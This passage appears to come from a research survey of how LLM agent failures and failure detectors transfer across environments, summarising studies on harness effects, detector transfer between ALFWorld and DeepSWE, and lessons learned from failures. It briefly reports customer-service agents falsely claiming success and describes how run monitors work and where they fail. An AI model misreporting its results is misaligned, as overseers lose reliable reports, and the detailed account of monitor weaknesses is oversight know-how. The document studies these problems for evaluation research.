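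The best evidence from software comes from *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), which ran three small coding models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51 in SWE-agent. The paper also labeled all 1,100 failed runs and found that a model's most common failures in one harness were not necessarily its most common in another. The failures also came from different sets of tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next left 37 tasks unsolved in OpenHands and 78 in SWE-agent, and the 37 were probably harder on average.

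Some harness effects are easy to trace. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared harnesses on ProgramBench, where agents test a program to learn how it behaves. One harness reduced pointless testing when the agent was stuck and encouraged more testing when it was too confident. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) varied only the information Claude Opus 4.5 received about earlier runs. Giving it raw records didn't change its mix of failures, but giving it summaries added a new kind of failure, in which it relied on outdated beliefs about its tools.

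It is hard to say in general whether the model or the harness matters more. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), changing the model moved the pass rate by 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 to 7.2. In *Pairing Matters*, changing the harness moved the pass rate by 28 to 44 points. *Pairing Matters* used smaller models and a wider range of harness designs, including a fixed repair procedure in which the model couldn't choose its own commands.

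Differences in model strength can't explain every change in the mix of failure types. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) tested three models in the same system for reproducing software bugs, and the models had similar numbers of failed runs (162, 180 and 179). Problems installing dependencies caused 27% of the failures with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11% with Kimi K2.5. Missing logs accounted for 7% of DeepSeek's failures and 31% of Kimi's.

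Differences between tasks can also be mistaken for differences between environments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested six agents on seven simulated websites, using the same failure classifier for each site. Accepting a misleading sign of success caused between 58% and 73% of failures on six of the sites, but only 29% on a version of the trading site Robinhood. The researchers think this is probably because the tasks and the kinds of alterations differed between sites. For example, Robinhood's alterations mostly affected the network, while Reddit's mostly affected the starting data.

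How an agent gets its information can change the result even when the model, harness and questions stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B scored 24.5% on a set of web research questions with live web access and 59.0% on the same questions with saved pages. In one live run, another agent was asked to name the richest person in the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It correctly identified China, but an outdated search result led it to name Zhong Shanshan instead of Zhang Yiming. A judge that read only the trajectory could easily mistake this for a reasoning failure.

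Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the instability of the live web, because the saved pages were also shorter and cleaner and always contained the relevant sources.

### What to hold fixed

A difference in failure proportions is good evidence of an environment effect only if the main alternatives have been ruled out. Researchers would need to match at least the following:

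- **Model:** each environment needs runs from the same models, with the same versions and reasoning settings. For HORIZON, this means comparing only the GPT runs across all four domains.
- **Harness:** the instructions, memory and handling of errors should stay the same. The available actions usually can't, so researchers should test more than one harness to see whether the difference persists.
- **Step limit:** a limit of 20 steps is generous for a task that needs 5 and impossible for one that needs 25. A limit of three times *H* would be fairer than a fixed number.
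- **Difficulty:** tasks of the same length can be much harder in one environment. Researchers could compare tasks on which the agent has similar success rates, and report failures as a share of all attempts as well as of failed runs.
- **Counting rules:** the judge needs the same definitions, the same part of each run and the same number of labels per run. *Agents' Last Exam* leaves timeouts and exhausted resources out of its failure breakdown, for example, while UniACE counts them.

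Even then, a few unusual tasks could produce much of the difference. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) address this by building new tasks around a suspected cause. If an agent analyzes a spreadsheet but never saves the report, they might give it a database query task that also requires saving a file. They attribute the failure to the agent's general behavior if there are at least three new tasks and it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. If it never recurs, they attribute it to the original task.

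Researchers could use the same method to compare a game with a repository if they built matching tasks in both. For example, an agent might have to deliver an object in the game and save a file in the repository, with the same number of steps before the final one. If the agent skipped the final step much more often in one environment, that difference would be easier to interpret than a gap between two broad categories of planning error.

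## Testing a failure detector outside the environment it was fitted on

Failure proportions describe a whole set of runs, but someone overseeing an agent usually needs to know whether a particular run is going wrong. A failure detector estimates this from signs in the trajectory. The TALES detectors apply fixed rules that each look for one kind of mistake, whereas the detectors in this section learn from labeled runs which signs go with failure. They don't have to identify the kind of mistake, so they could still work after the mix of failures changes, as long as the relationship between each sign and the outcome stays the same.

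### How a detector combines evidence

The signs come in different forms. A check, such as whether the game accepted a command, gives a yes or no, while a model's uncertainty is a number. Vazhentsev and colleagues put both on the same scale by calculating a log-likelihood ratio for each sign:

Λⱼ = log[*P*(*e*ⱼ | success) ÷ *P*(*e*ⱼ | failure)]

Here *e*ⱼ is the observed sign, and the two probabilities describe how common it is among successful and failed training runs. The ratio is positive if the sign is more common in successful runs, negative if it is more common in failed ones and zero if it makes no difference. The detector starts from the overall success rate π and adds up the evidence:

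log-odds of success = log[π ÷ (1 − π)] + Λ₁ + Λ₂ + …

In the following invented example, half of the runs succeed in each of two environments, a household game and a set of coding tasks. A failed check is a rejected command in the game or a failing test in the coding tasks.

| | Household game | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with a failed check | 30% | 80% |
| Failed runs with a failed check | 75% | 64% |
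| Log-likelihood ratio of a failed check | −0.92 | +0.22 |
| Chance of success after a failed check | 29% | 56% |
| Chance of success without one | 74% | 36% |

In the game, the log ratio is log(0.30 ÷ 0.75) = −0.92. The starting log-odds are zero, so the chance of success after a failed check is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^0.92), or 29%. In the coding tasks, a failed check slightly raises the chance of success. Good programmers often write a test that reproduces the bug, watch it fail and then fix the code, and an agent with no failed checks may not have run any tests.

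The detector fitted on the game would rank the coding runs in the wrong order. It would give runs with a failing test a 29% chance of success and runs without one a 74% chance, even though runs with a failing test succeed more often.

Other evidence can strengthen or offset a failed check. Suppose a high uncertainty score is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones in both environments, which gives it a log-likelihood ratio of −0.69. A game run with a failed check and a high score then has a 17% chance of success. In the coding tasks, the chance is 38% because the failed check partly offsets the high score.

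Adding the ratios assumes that the signs are independent once the outcome is known. Signs from successive steps of a run rarely are, since an agent's uncertainty at one step often persists to the next. If every pair of *K* uncertainty scores has a correlation of ρ, the scores carry as much information as *K* ÷ [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, scores from 20 steps carry as much information as about two independent scores. A detector that treats the steps as independent therefore becomes overconfident on long runs, which matters when it is moved from a game to a repository because the lengths of their runs can differ greatly.

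### Measuring how well a detector ranks runs

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They discard the most suspicious runs one at a time and track the quality of those that remain, up to the point where half are gone. They then compare the area under this curve with the areas for a random ranking and a perfect one:

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random) ÷ (area for perfect − area for random)

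A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has a PRR of 0, and a detector that tends to discard successful runs first has a negative PRR. Suppose two of four runs failed, and a detector discards a failed run first and a successful one second. The success rate of the remaining runs goes from 50% to 67% and back to 50%, while a perfect ranking would take it from 50% to 67% to 100%. The detector's PRR is 0.4. Discarding the same two runs in the opposite order would give a PRR of −0.4.

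Many other studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. A random ranking gets 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. For example, if agents fail 10% of runs on easy tasks and 90% on an equal number of hard ones, a predictor that ranks runs only by whether the task is hard gets an AUROC of 0.90. It can't tell a failed run from a successful run of the same task, and recognizing hard tasks in a game wouldn't help it detect failures in a code repository.

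The same problem could affect the PRR figures for ALFWorld and DeepSWE. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task once, so the figures can't separate hard tasks from runs that went wrong.

### Moving a detector within one kind of task

The study by Vazhentsev and colleagues covers 15 environments: five for coding, four for answering questions by searching, and six interactive ones, including three customer service simulations, WebArena, ALFWorld and OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. They tested five models in 80 combinations of benchmark, model and harness. Their main methods are:

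- **Checks only**, which adds up the ratios for the yes-or-no checks.
- **Fused scores**, which add one measure of model uncertainty, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words or the confidence it reported when asked.
- **Structured fusion**, which uses several uncertainty measures and treats the length of the run, its earlier steps and its final step as separate evidence.

They compared these with 11 other methods, including logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature. When they fitted and tested the methods in the same environment, structured fusion had an average PRR of 0.45 and logistic regression 0.42.

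The fused scores held up well when the researchers changed the model, the harness or both within the same benchmark, and when they moved between four similar coding benchmarks. On average, the version with stated confidence lost no performance, while structured fusion lost 0.06 and logistic regression lost 0.19. The more flexible methods had probably learned details of a particular model or harness. Transfer between the four coding benchmarks is also easier because they use largely the same checks, such as whether the code has syntax errors.

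A detector that relies on wording can perform poorly even on related tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied a detector for runs in which a customer service agent wrongly reports success. The detector had an AUROC of only 0.69 when moved between airline and retail tasks without new labels, because it depended on vocabulary specific to each business.

### Between WebArena and OSWorld

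An agent clicks and types on both websites and desktop programs, so they have more in common than a game and a code repository do. Vazhentsev and colleagues also used the same model for both, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same checks for whether its actions ran without errors, whether the screen changed and whether the run ended in a cycle of useless actions.

The detectors still ranked runs better than chance after the move, but most lost accuracy:

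| Method | WebArena to OSWorld | OSWorld to WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Fused score with stated confidence | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Structured fusion | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Number of steps, with no fitting | 0.35 | 0.37 |

For this pair of environments, treating longer runs as more likely to have failed worked better than any of the transferred detectors, averaged over the two directions. This rule needs no training data.

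Unlabeled runs from the new environment helped here. The researchers rescaled each uncertainty score *u* so that its average μ and spread *s* in the target environment matched those in the source:

new *u* = μ(source) + [*s*(source) ÷ *s*(target)] × [*u* − μ(target)]

Rescaling OSWorld uncertainty scores to match the average and spread in WebArena brought the fused score close to its best result, and labeled runs added little. For example, if uncertainty averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 in WebArena, and 4 with a spread of 1 in OSWorld, an OSWorld score of 5 becomes 2.5. The main problem was apparently that the same level of doubt produced different numbers in the two environments.

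### Between ALFWorld and DeepSWE

The test that comes closest to this report's question moved detectors between ALFWorld and DeepSWE. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ran in both environments. They used two harnesses in ALFWorld and one in DeepSWE, which gives four transfers in each direction. The table shows average PRR:

| Method | Fitted and tested in ALFWorld | DeepSWE to ALFWorld | Fitted and tested in DeepSWE | ALFWorld to DeepSWE |
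|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 0.65 | −0.37 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Fused score with word probabilities | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Fused score with stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Structured fusion | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Nearly all of the transferred detectors rank runs about as well as chance, and some do worse. Detectors tested in the environment they were fitted on could use every check available there, while the transferred ones used only the three checks that both environments share. The DeepSWE column also includes a third model. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a fall from 0.65 to −0.37.

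The worst result was a PRR of −0.70, for the checks-only detector from DeepSWE on GPT-OSS-20B in one ALFWorld harness. In the same runs, the share of checks that passed had a PRR of 0.93. The contrast suggests that the checks were highly informative about success, but the detector treated signs of success as signs of failure.

One explanation is that the checks predicted different outcomes in the two environments, as in the invented example. Another is that long runs may have scored higher because they had more steps at which a passed check could add to the score. In most of the ALFWorld setups, long runs were also more likely to fail. The paper doesn't give the weight of each check, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributed.

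Unlabeled runs didn't help this time, and both the fused score and logistic regression still performed close to random. Rescaling preserves the order of the uncertainty scores, so it can correct a change in their scale but not in their direction. It also doesn't change the checks' weights.

Labeled runs did help when the researchers used them to update the average uncertainty the detector expects in successful and failed runs. They moved each average toward the new data, and moved it further when the difference was large compared with the noise. With 10 to 15 labeled runs, the fused score ranked runs better than the raw uncertainty scores it was built on, but logistic regression still did worse than the raw scores.

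Those 10 to 15 runs must include at least two successes and two failures for the update to work. Qwen succeeded in 89% of its completed ALFWorld runs in one harness. At that rate, a random sample of 15 runs has about an even chance of containing fewer than two failures. A developer with 30 to 50 labeled runs could instead fit a fused score from scratch, which worked well in the researchers' tests within single environments.

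### How far the ALFWorld–DeepSWE result reaches

Moving a detector from DeepSWE to ALFWorld provides stronger evidence about transfer than the reverse. Detectors fitted on ALFWorld reached 0.83 there, so a transferred detector could also have scored high. Detectors fitted on DeepSWE reached only about 0.07 to 0.22 there, so a detector from ALFWorld could score near zero and still be only slightly worse. A language model that judged the last ten steps of each run scored 0.41 on ALFWorld but −0.02 on DeepSWE. The poor results on DeepSWE therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict failure there.

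"Failure" also meant something different in each environment. An ALFWorld run succeeds if the agent reaches the goal. On DeepSWE, none of the three models fully solved a task, so the researchers counted a run as a success for training if it passed more hidden tests than the median run. The detectors therefore had to separate better partial solutions from worse ones, and they might do better with a stronger model that fully solves some tasks.

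The harness changed along with the domain, so the move from a game to software may not explain the whole loss. Changing only the harness on question-answering tasks had almost no effect on the fused scores, which suggests that the domain explains most of the loss. But the coding harness differs from the ALFWorld harnesses in more ways than the question-answering harnesses differ from each other.

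The main results cover only runs that the agent finished itself. The researchers left out runs that hit a step limit, ran out of context or crashed, because these are failures by definition and easy to flag. This removed 54 of Qwen's 140 ALFWorld runs in one harness and 48 of 113 runs on DeepSWE. The excluded runs probably include many in which the agent was stuck in a loop, which is one of the failures with the clearest counterpart outside games.

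Counting unfinished runs as failures can make detection look much better. In WebArena, it raised the PRR of the step count from 0.29 to 0.62. A game-trained detector might therefore catch runaway coding agents better than the transfer results suggest, but a simple step counter would catch them too.

Most of these scores also use the whole run, so they come too late to save it. In WebArena, every method tested had a PRR below 0.15 after two to four steps, and structured fusion reached 0.29 after eight.

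### One sign with two meanings in the same shop

Even within one environment, the same sign can appear when an agent is stuck and when it is making progress. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) describes two WebShop runs overseen by AgentGuard, a monitor with fixed rules. One rule warns the agent when the page hasn't changed. In one task, the agent was stuck repeating searches, and the warning helped it move on. In the other, the agent had correctly selected options for a product, which also leaves the page unchanged. After the same warning, it left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

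A detector that learns one ratio for "page unchanged" would average unchanged pages that follow a failed search with those that follow a correct option selection. If most unchanged pages in its training data followed failed searches, it would treat correct selections as a sign of failure. Recording the previous action as well would separate the two cases. A detector moved from ALFWorld to a repository would have the same problem, because one of its checks is whether the state changed, and reading a file changes nothing but is often the right thing to do.

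Sentry, which Ji and colleagues built, uses a language model to read the agent's last five steps before deciding whether the agent needs help. People agreed with this decision in 86% of 200 cases. When the researchers removed the check and let Sentry intervene regardless, the average WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 that an agent earned without help.

They also compared AgentGuard's rules across several environments. The rules raised the average WebShop reward from 0.170 to 0.258 but made no clear difference in AppWorld, the set of simulated phone apps, where agents passed 25.6% of checks without the rules and 25.1% with them. These results show how much a warning's effect depends on context, but they don't test whether a detector carries over from games to software, because none of Sentry's four benchmarks is a game.

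Whether advice helps also depends on context. Sentry keeps notes on how agents recovered from earlier failures, and shows an agent a few of them only when Sentry detects a similar failure. Agents that also had all the notes in view throughout the task did worse, with WebShop reward falling from 0.364 to 0.296.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Even a detector that ranks runs well can do harm if it interrupts runs that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to predict failure on two sets of research questions, HotPotQA and GAIA. Its AUROC on new questions was 0.94. The researchers then used it in ALFWorld without training it on any ALFWorld runs. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

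The effect on the success rate depends on the share of runs that would fail without help (*p*), the share of those that the alarms rescue (*r*) and the share of good runs that they ruin (*d*):

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, about 89% of runs failed without the alarms. The alarms turned 12% of those failures into successes, but caused 56% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. The expected gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, and two other models gained about one percentage point or less.

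This is weak evidence that the detector's ability to identify failing runs carried over. When nearly nine in ten runs are failing, random alarms would also occur mostly in failing runs. On HotPotQA, where the detector was accurate but most runs succeeded, alarms lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 25 percentage points.

A difference in the overall failure rate also causes a problem when a detector moves to a new environment. This rate sets the starting term in the log-odds formula, which is the same for every run, so a wrong value doesn't affect the ranking or the PRR. But it changes how many runs cross a fixed alarm threshold, so a detector could rank runs well in the new environment and still raise far too many alarms, or almost none.

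### A WebShop predictor in three text worlds

In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied a predictor trained on WebShop runs to ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and found that a predictor with poor accuracy can still be useful for some purposes. They trained agents in a simulation of WebShop, in which a language model generates the pages and judges whether each purchase meets the request. These judgments are sometimes wrong, and checking them means replaying the agent's actions in the actual WebShop environment. The researchers trained a simple word-based predictor on 13,248 replayed runs to estimate which simulated runs would succeed in the actual environment.

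In all three text worlds, the predictor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 50%, the same as a predictor that always gives one answer. Its raw accuracy was 82–98% because one outcome was much more common than the other. Predictors trained on local runs reached a balanced accuracy of 66% in ALFWorld, 63% in TextWorld and 50% in ScienceWorld.

The predictor was still good at choosing which ALFWorld runs to check. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task and gives each one an "advantage", which determines how strongly the agent learns to repeat or avoid it. In simplified form:

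advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If the simulator marks four runs as successes and four as failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one of those successes is false, correcting it raises the remaining successes to +1.29 and moves the failures, including the corrected run, to −0.77. But if the simulator marks all eight runs as successes and all of them are false, every advantage is zero before and after the correction. The most valuable groups to check are therefore those where a correction is likely to change the advantages, which aren't always the ones with the most errors.

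Mao and colleagues used the WebShop predictor to choose 16 of 64 groups of ALFWorld runs on this basis. Checking those groups changed the advantages by an average of 0.419, compared with 0.417 for groups chosen with a local predictor and 0.233 for groups chosen at random. When they instead chose the groups with the most predicted errors, the WebShop predictor did worse than the local one (0.322 against 0.398). The two predictors did equally well in ScienceWorld, but only three of the 64 groups there had any advantages to correct. They didn't test choosing groups in TextWorld.

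Most of the benefit in ALFWorld probably came from the selection rule, which favors groups with a mix of reported successes and failures and can find them without an accurate predictor. In one set of WebShop runs, assigning every run the same chance of success produced a change of 0.420, compared with 0.471 for the trained predictor and 0.235 for random selection.

However, a large change in the advantages doesn't guarantee better training. WebShop agents trained with the constant probability succeeded on 55.5% of test tasks, compared with 61.0% for those trained with the real predictor. The researchers didn't train agents on the groups selected in ALFWorld, so they don't know whether the WebShop predictor would improve an agent there.

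## Testing whether lessons from failures carry over

Many agents try to learn from their mistakes. After a failed run, the agent writes a lesson, such as "if a command fails twice, look for another way", and reads it before later tasks. Researchers can test whether the lesson helps at increasing distances from the original failure:

1. on the task that the agent failed
2. on a new task in the same environment
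3. on a task in a different environment

Each test needs to compare the same agent with and without the lesson, because results vary from run to run. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row about 41% of the time. If it is then given a lesson and succeeds on the fifth attempt, the success may be due to luck.

Researchers also need to measure overall success, because a lesson that prevents one failure can cause others. For example, an agent that learns never to open cupboards will avoid getting stuck on a locked one, but it will also miss anything inside the unlocked ones.

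### Measuring whether an agent avoids a known failure

*BenchTrace* measures both avoidance and overall success. Its 1,821 annotated episodes come from six environments: Jericho, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, the grid world BabyAI, simulated web shopping, and simulated group travel planning. Two AI models labeled the failures in each episode, and a person settled their disagreements about the most important failures.

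A test has three steps:

1. The agent studies an episode that contains a certain kind of failure, such as walking back and forth between two rooms.
2. In some tests, it then studies several other episodes that don't contain that kind of failure.
3. It takes over a recorded run just before the same kind of failure occurred, and continues from there.

The failure avoidance rate is the share of these tests in which the agent avoids the failure:

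failure avoidance rate = tests in which the agent avoids the failure ÷ all tests

A program decides whether the agent avoided the original failure. For a single-step mistake, the agent must not trigger any of the environment's responses to the original mistake. For a longer failure, such as a loop, no stretch of the new run may reproduce half or more of the original observations. In 132 cases where a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed, the program gave the same answer as they did 81.8% of the time. It was less accurate for failures of strategy (74.2%) than for single-step mistakes (88.6%).

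The lesson can come from the same episode as the test, from another episode of the same subtask, or from a different subtask. In Jericho, each subtask is a separate adventure game. The table shows Jericho results for Qwen3-32B when the agent studied no other episodes between the lesson and the test. Each score is the agent's progress through the game as a percentage, and the scores with lessons are averages across six learning methods.

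| Source of the lesson | Avoidance without lessons | Avoidance with lessons | Score without lessons | Score with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same episode | 23.3% | 33.4% | 23.2 | 25.5 |
| Another episode of the same game | 44.4% | 39.8% | 21.2 | 24.0 |
| A different game | 26.7% | 34.7% | 23.9 | 20.9 |

Agents given lessons from a different game avoided the target failure somewhat more often, but with all six learning methods they scored lower than the agent with no lessons. The researchers think the agents applied details of one game too rigidly in another. After playing *Detective*, for example, one agent recorded that it should go west to the street and never enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home, a lesson that is useless in any other game. Another lesson from *Detective*, to examine any object that a character hands over, could help in many games.

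The avoidance rates are less consistent than the scores. They don't fall steadily as the lesson's source becomes more distant, and lessons from the same game appear to have slightly reduced avoidance. Each percentage seems to be based on 30 cases or fewer, so one case can change it by three or four points.

Average avoidance fell from 33.4% to 21.9% when nine other episodes came between the lesson and a test on the same episode. The researchers also conclude from this that agents forget lessons as they study more episodes. But avoidance also fell for the agent without lessons, from 23.3% to 8.3%. Since that agent had no lessons to forget, the tests with more episodes in between may have been harder.

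Understanding the original failure seems to help. Across all six environments, agents avoided 48.5% of single-step mistakes when the model had correctly located and explained the earlier failure, compared with 37.3% otherwise. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each produced a fully correct analysis in fewer than 30% of episodes.

All of these tests stay within one environment. The researchers left software engineering and web browsing for future work and noted that failures there may differ in kind.

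### Repairing old tasks without improving on new ones

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten language models on a wider range of tasks. The tasks come from ALFWorld, WebShop, a corrected version of WebArena, and τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The paper also tests three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank keeps a collection of short notes, SkillOpt edits one document of instructions, and Evo-Harness adds guidance to the harness.

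For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The agent started with no lessons, worked through these tasks one at a time and learned only from its failed runs. It never received a score or a correct solution. After each change to its lessons, it retried the tasks that had prompted the change. Periodically, the researchers also tested it on new tasks from the same environment.

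The agents solved some of the old tasks but rarely got better at new ones:

- **WebArena:** agents solved 3.5% to 15.4% of the tasks they retried, but most finished with the same success rate on new tasks as at the start, or a lower one. On the forum site, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, or from 7 to 2 of the 27 new tasks.
- **WebShop:** most scores on new tasks changed little or fell. With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B was an exception, rising from 21.6 to 32.2 with SkillOpt.
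- **ALFWorld:** even 800 practice tasks produced no lasting improvement on new ones.

Some retries might have succeeded without a lesson, so the recovery figures probably overstate how much the lessons helped, which further weakens the case for learning from failure.

### How agents misread their failures

Zhao and colleagues had three people compare the agents' lessons with the runs that produced them. They found four kinds of error:

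- **False success:** the agent treats something that contributed to the failure as good practice. In one ALFWorld run, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. Its lesson praised the exhaustive search.
- **Misattribution:** the agent blames the wrong cause. A WebArena agent opened a category with a similar name to the one requested. Its lesson was to check the category label on the page, which it had already done. It needed to compare that label with the request.
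- **Distortion:** the agent drops a condition from a correct observation. In WebShop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. One lesson said that it must always click this button on a results page, which would stop it from ever opening a product.
- **Harmful guidance:** the agent turns a wrong conclusion into an instruction. One customer-service lesson said to transfer customers to a human if they couldn't find a setting after three explanations. Agents later followed this rule in two conversations where they still had repairs to try.

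The table shows how often reviewers found each error in lessons stored with Evo-Harness, the only method for which they reviewed both models. The count doesn't include WebArena. One lesson update can contain several errors, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Environment | Model | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 29.9% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.2% |
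| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.2% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | 27.9% | 44.2% | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.7% | 24.6% | 26.2% | 23.0% |

All four errors are common in all three environments, which is some evidence that the labels carry over. Both models blamed the wrong cause most often in customer service and least often in WebShop. But the τ²-Bench percentages seem to come from only about 40 updates per model, so gaps of a few points mean little. Qwen's rate of false success also depended on the storage method, and was 34% to 44% with the other two methods.

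Wrong lessons are only part of the problem, because correct ones often didn't help on new tasks either. The researchers kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct and tested them in five combinations of model, method and environment. Recovery on old tasks improved modestly in all five, but in four of them, final scores on new tasks were no better than without lessons. Many of the correct lessons were specific to steps and conditions of the original task.

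### Learning from successes

Using Qwen3.5-27B, Zhao and colleagues found that agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful runs than from failed ones. Learning from successes gave the best final results on all four WebArena sites and, with SkillOpt, in WebShop. In ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, it also gave larger gains than learning from failures. Learning from a mixture of the two usually gave results in between. Telling the agent why it had failed, or letting it return to the environment to investigate, helped less.

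A successful run shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed run may show only that one route doesn't, leaving the agent to guess which of the others would. But the successes and failures also came from different tasks. The model had solved the tasks behind the successes in all three attempts and had never solved the ones behind the failures. Lessons from unusually hard tasks may apply to fewer ordinary ones, whether or not the run succeeded.

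Ji and colleagues combine the two in their monitor, Sentry, which saves a note about a failure only after checking that the agent recovered. These notes did help on new tasks.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) also reports that an agent improved by learning from failures. The researchers trained 28 adapters, small additions to a model's weights, on failed tasks from the easiest level of GAIA. On 86 new tasks from the next level, the adapters raised accuracy from 40.7% to 51.2%, all from nine tasks that the agent had previously failed. If the researchers used the adapters only on failed tasks, the test could not show whether the adapters would have made the agent fail tasks it had previously completed.

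A lesson's form and its fit with the new task may therefore matter as much as whether it came from a failure. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods and similarly found that, in tasks that require actions, stored procedures and long-term memories helped more when they matched the structure of the new task.

### The best repair depends on the agent

A repair can also fail to carry over because a different agent has to use it. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied repairs that replace one action in a failed run and let the agent continue from there. They measured the benefit of each repair as

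net gain = chance of success after the new action − chance of success after the original action

In one ALFWorld run, the best repair for Qwen2.5-7B was to go to the fridge at the first step. That repair didn't help the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which already succeeded from that point on its own. Its best repair was to go to the fridge at step 20.

Developers often test repairs with a stronger model or a single predictable replay instead of the agent that will use them. Liao and Liang found that this led to worse choices of repair in both ALFWorld and WebShop, and all ten of their planned tests confirmed it. In ALFWorld, the 7B model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower when the 14B model chose its repairs than when its own runs guided the choice. In WebShop, its average reward was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

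Repairs could help less in WebShop to begin with, so the smaller loss there doesn't mean that the choice mattered less. The 14B model's choices lost 45% of the benefit of choosing carefully in WebShop, compared with 36% in ALFWorld.

When the researchers fixed the step and compared only the choice of action, the two environments gave different results. In ALFWorld, other models' choices were about as good as the 7B model's own, and at most steps one action was best for every model. In WebShop, a single action was rarely best for every model, and another model's choices were clearly worse than the 7B model's own.

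This study tests whether a finding about repairs holds in two environments, not whether a repair found in ALFWorld helps in WebShop. It still gives another reason to use the same model when comparing environments.

### From a simulated laboratory to a code repository

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, did move experience between different environments. They used Qwen3.5-9B and four small sets of tasks:

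- 22 SWE-bench issues from xarray, a Python library for working with data
- 21 AppWorld tasks that involve managing files
- 22 ScienceWorld tasks that involve measuring temperatures and melting points
- 44 tasks that involve correcting faulty queries to a financial database

The agent kept full records of earlier attempts instead of writing lessons, and read them before each new task. One version kept only successful attempts, at most one per task. The other kept the best attempt from each round, even if it had failed. The researchers also trained the model's weights in both versions, but for part of the transfer test they restored the original weights and carried over only the records.

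| | SWE-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 22 | 21 |
| Average success without experience | 13.4% | 57.7% |
| Best average with records from the same environment, original weights | 39.4% | 78.2% |
| Effect of records from each of the other three environments | Higher success in both versions | Lower success in both versions |

Records from ScienceWorld helped the agent repair software, but so did records from AppWorld and the database tasks. In AppWorld, records from all three other environments hurt the agent's performance. Moving the trained weights along with the records raised and lowered success in the same cases, while moving the weights alone had mixed effects. Whether reinforcement learning in one environment improves performance in another is a separate question.

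The evidence is thin. The transfer test used one trained agent for each version and source environment, all from a single ordering of the tasks. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make the tasks more varied. With 22 tasks, one task going from never solved to always solved raises the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. All the SWE-bench tasks come from one repository. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their results don't show which parts of the transferred behavior caused the changes.

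One possible explanation is that the records taught the agent to finish within the turn limit. Without them, it often reached the limit before submitting anything. In one SWE-bench attempt, its patch produced matching outputs by turn 38, but it then sent a badly formatted submission and ran out of turns. Any set of short, completed runs might encourage an agent to work faster, even runs from ScienceWorld, where tasks end automatically and have no submission step.

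The same habit could do harm in AppWorld, where the agent already succeeded more than half the time. In the database tasks, agents with records increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. An agent that learned to skip such checks might finish more coding tasks but make more mistakes with someone's files. This explanation would fit the results, but the researchers did not test it.

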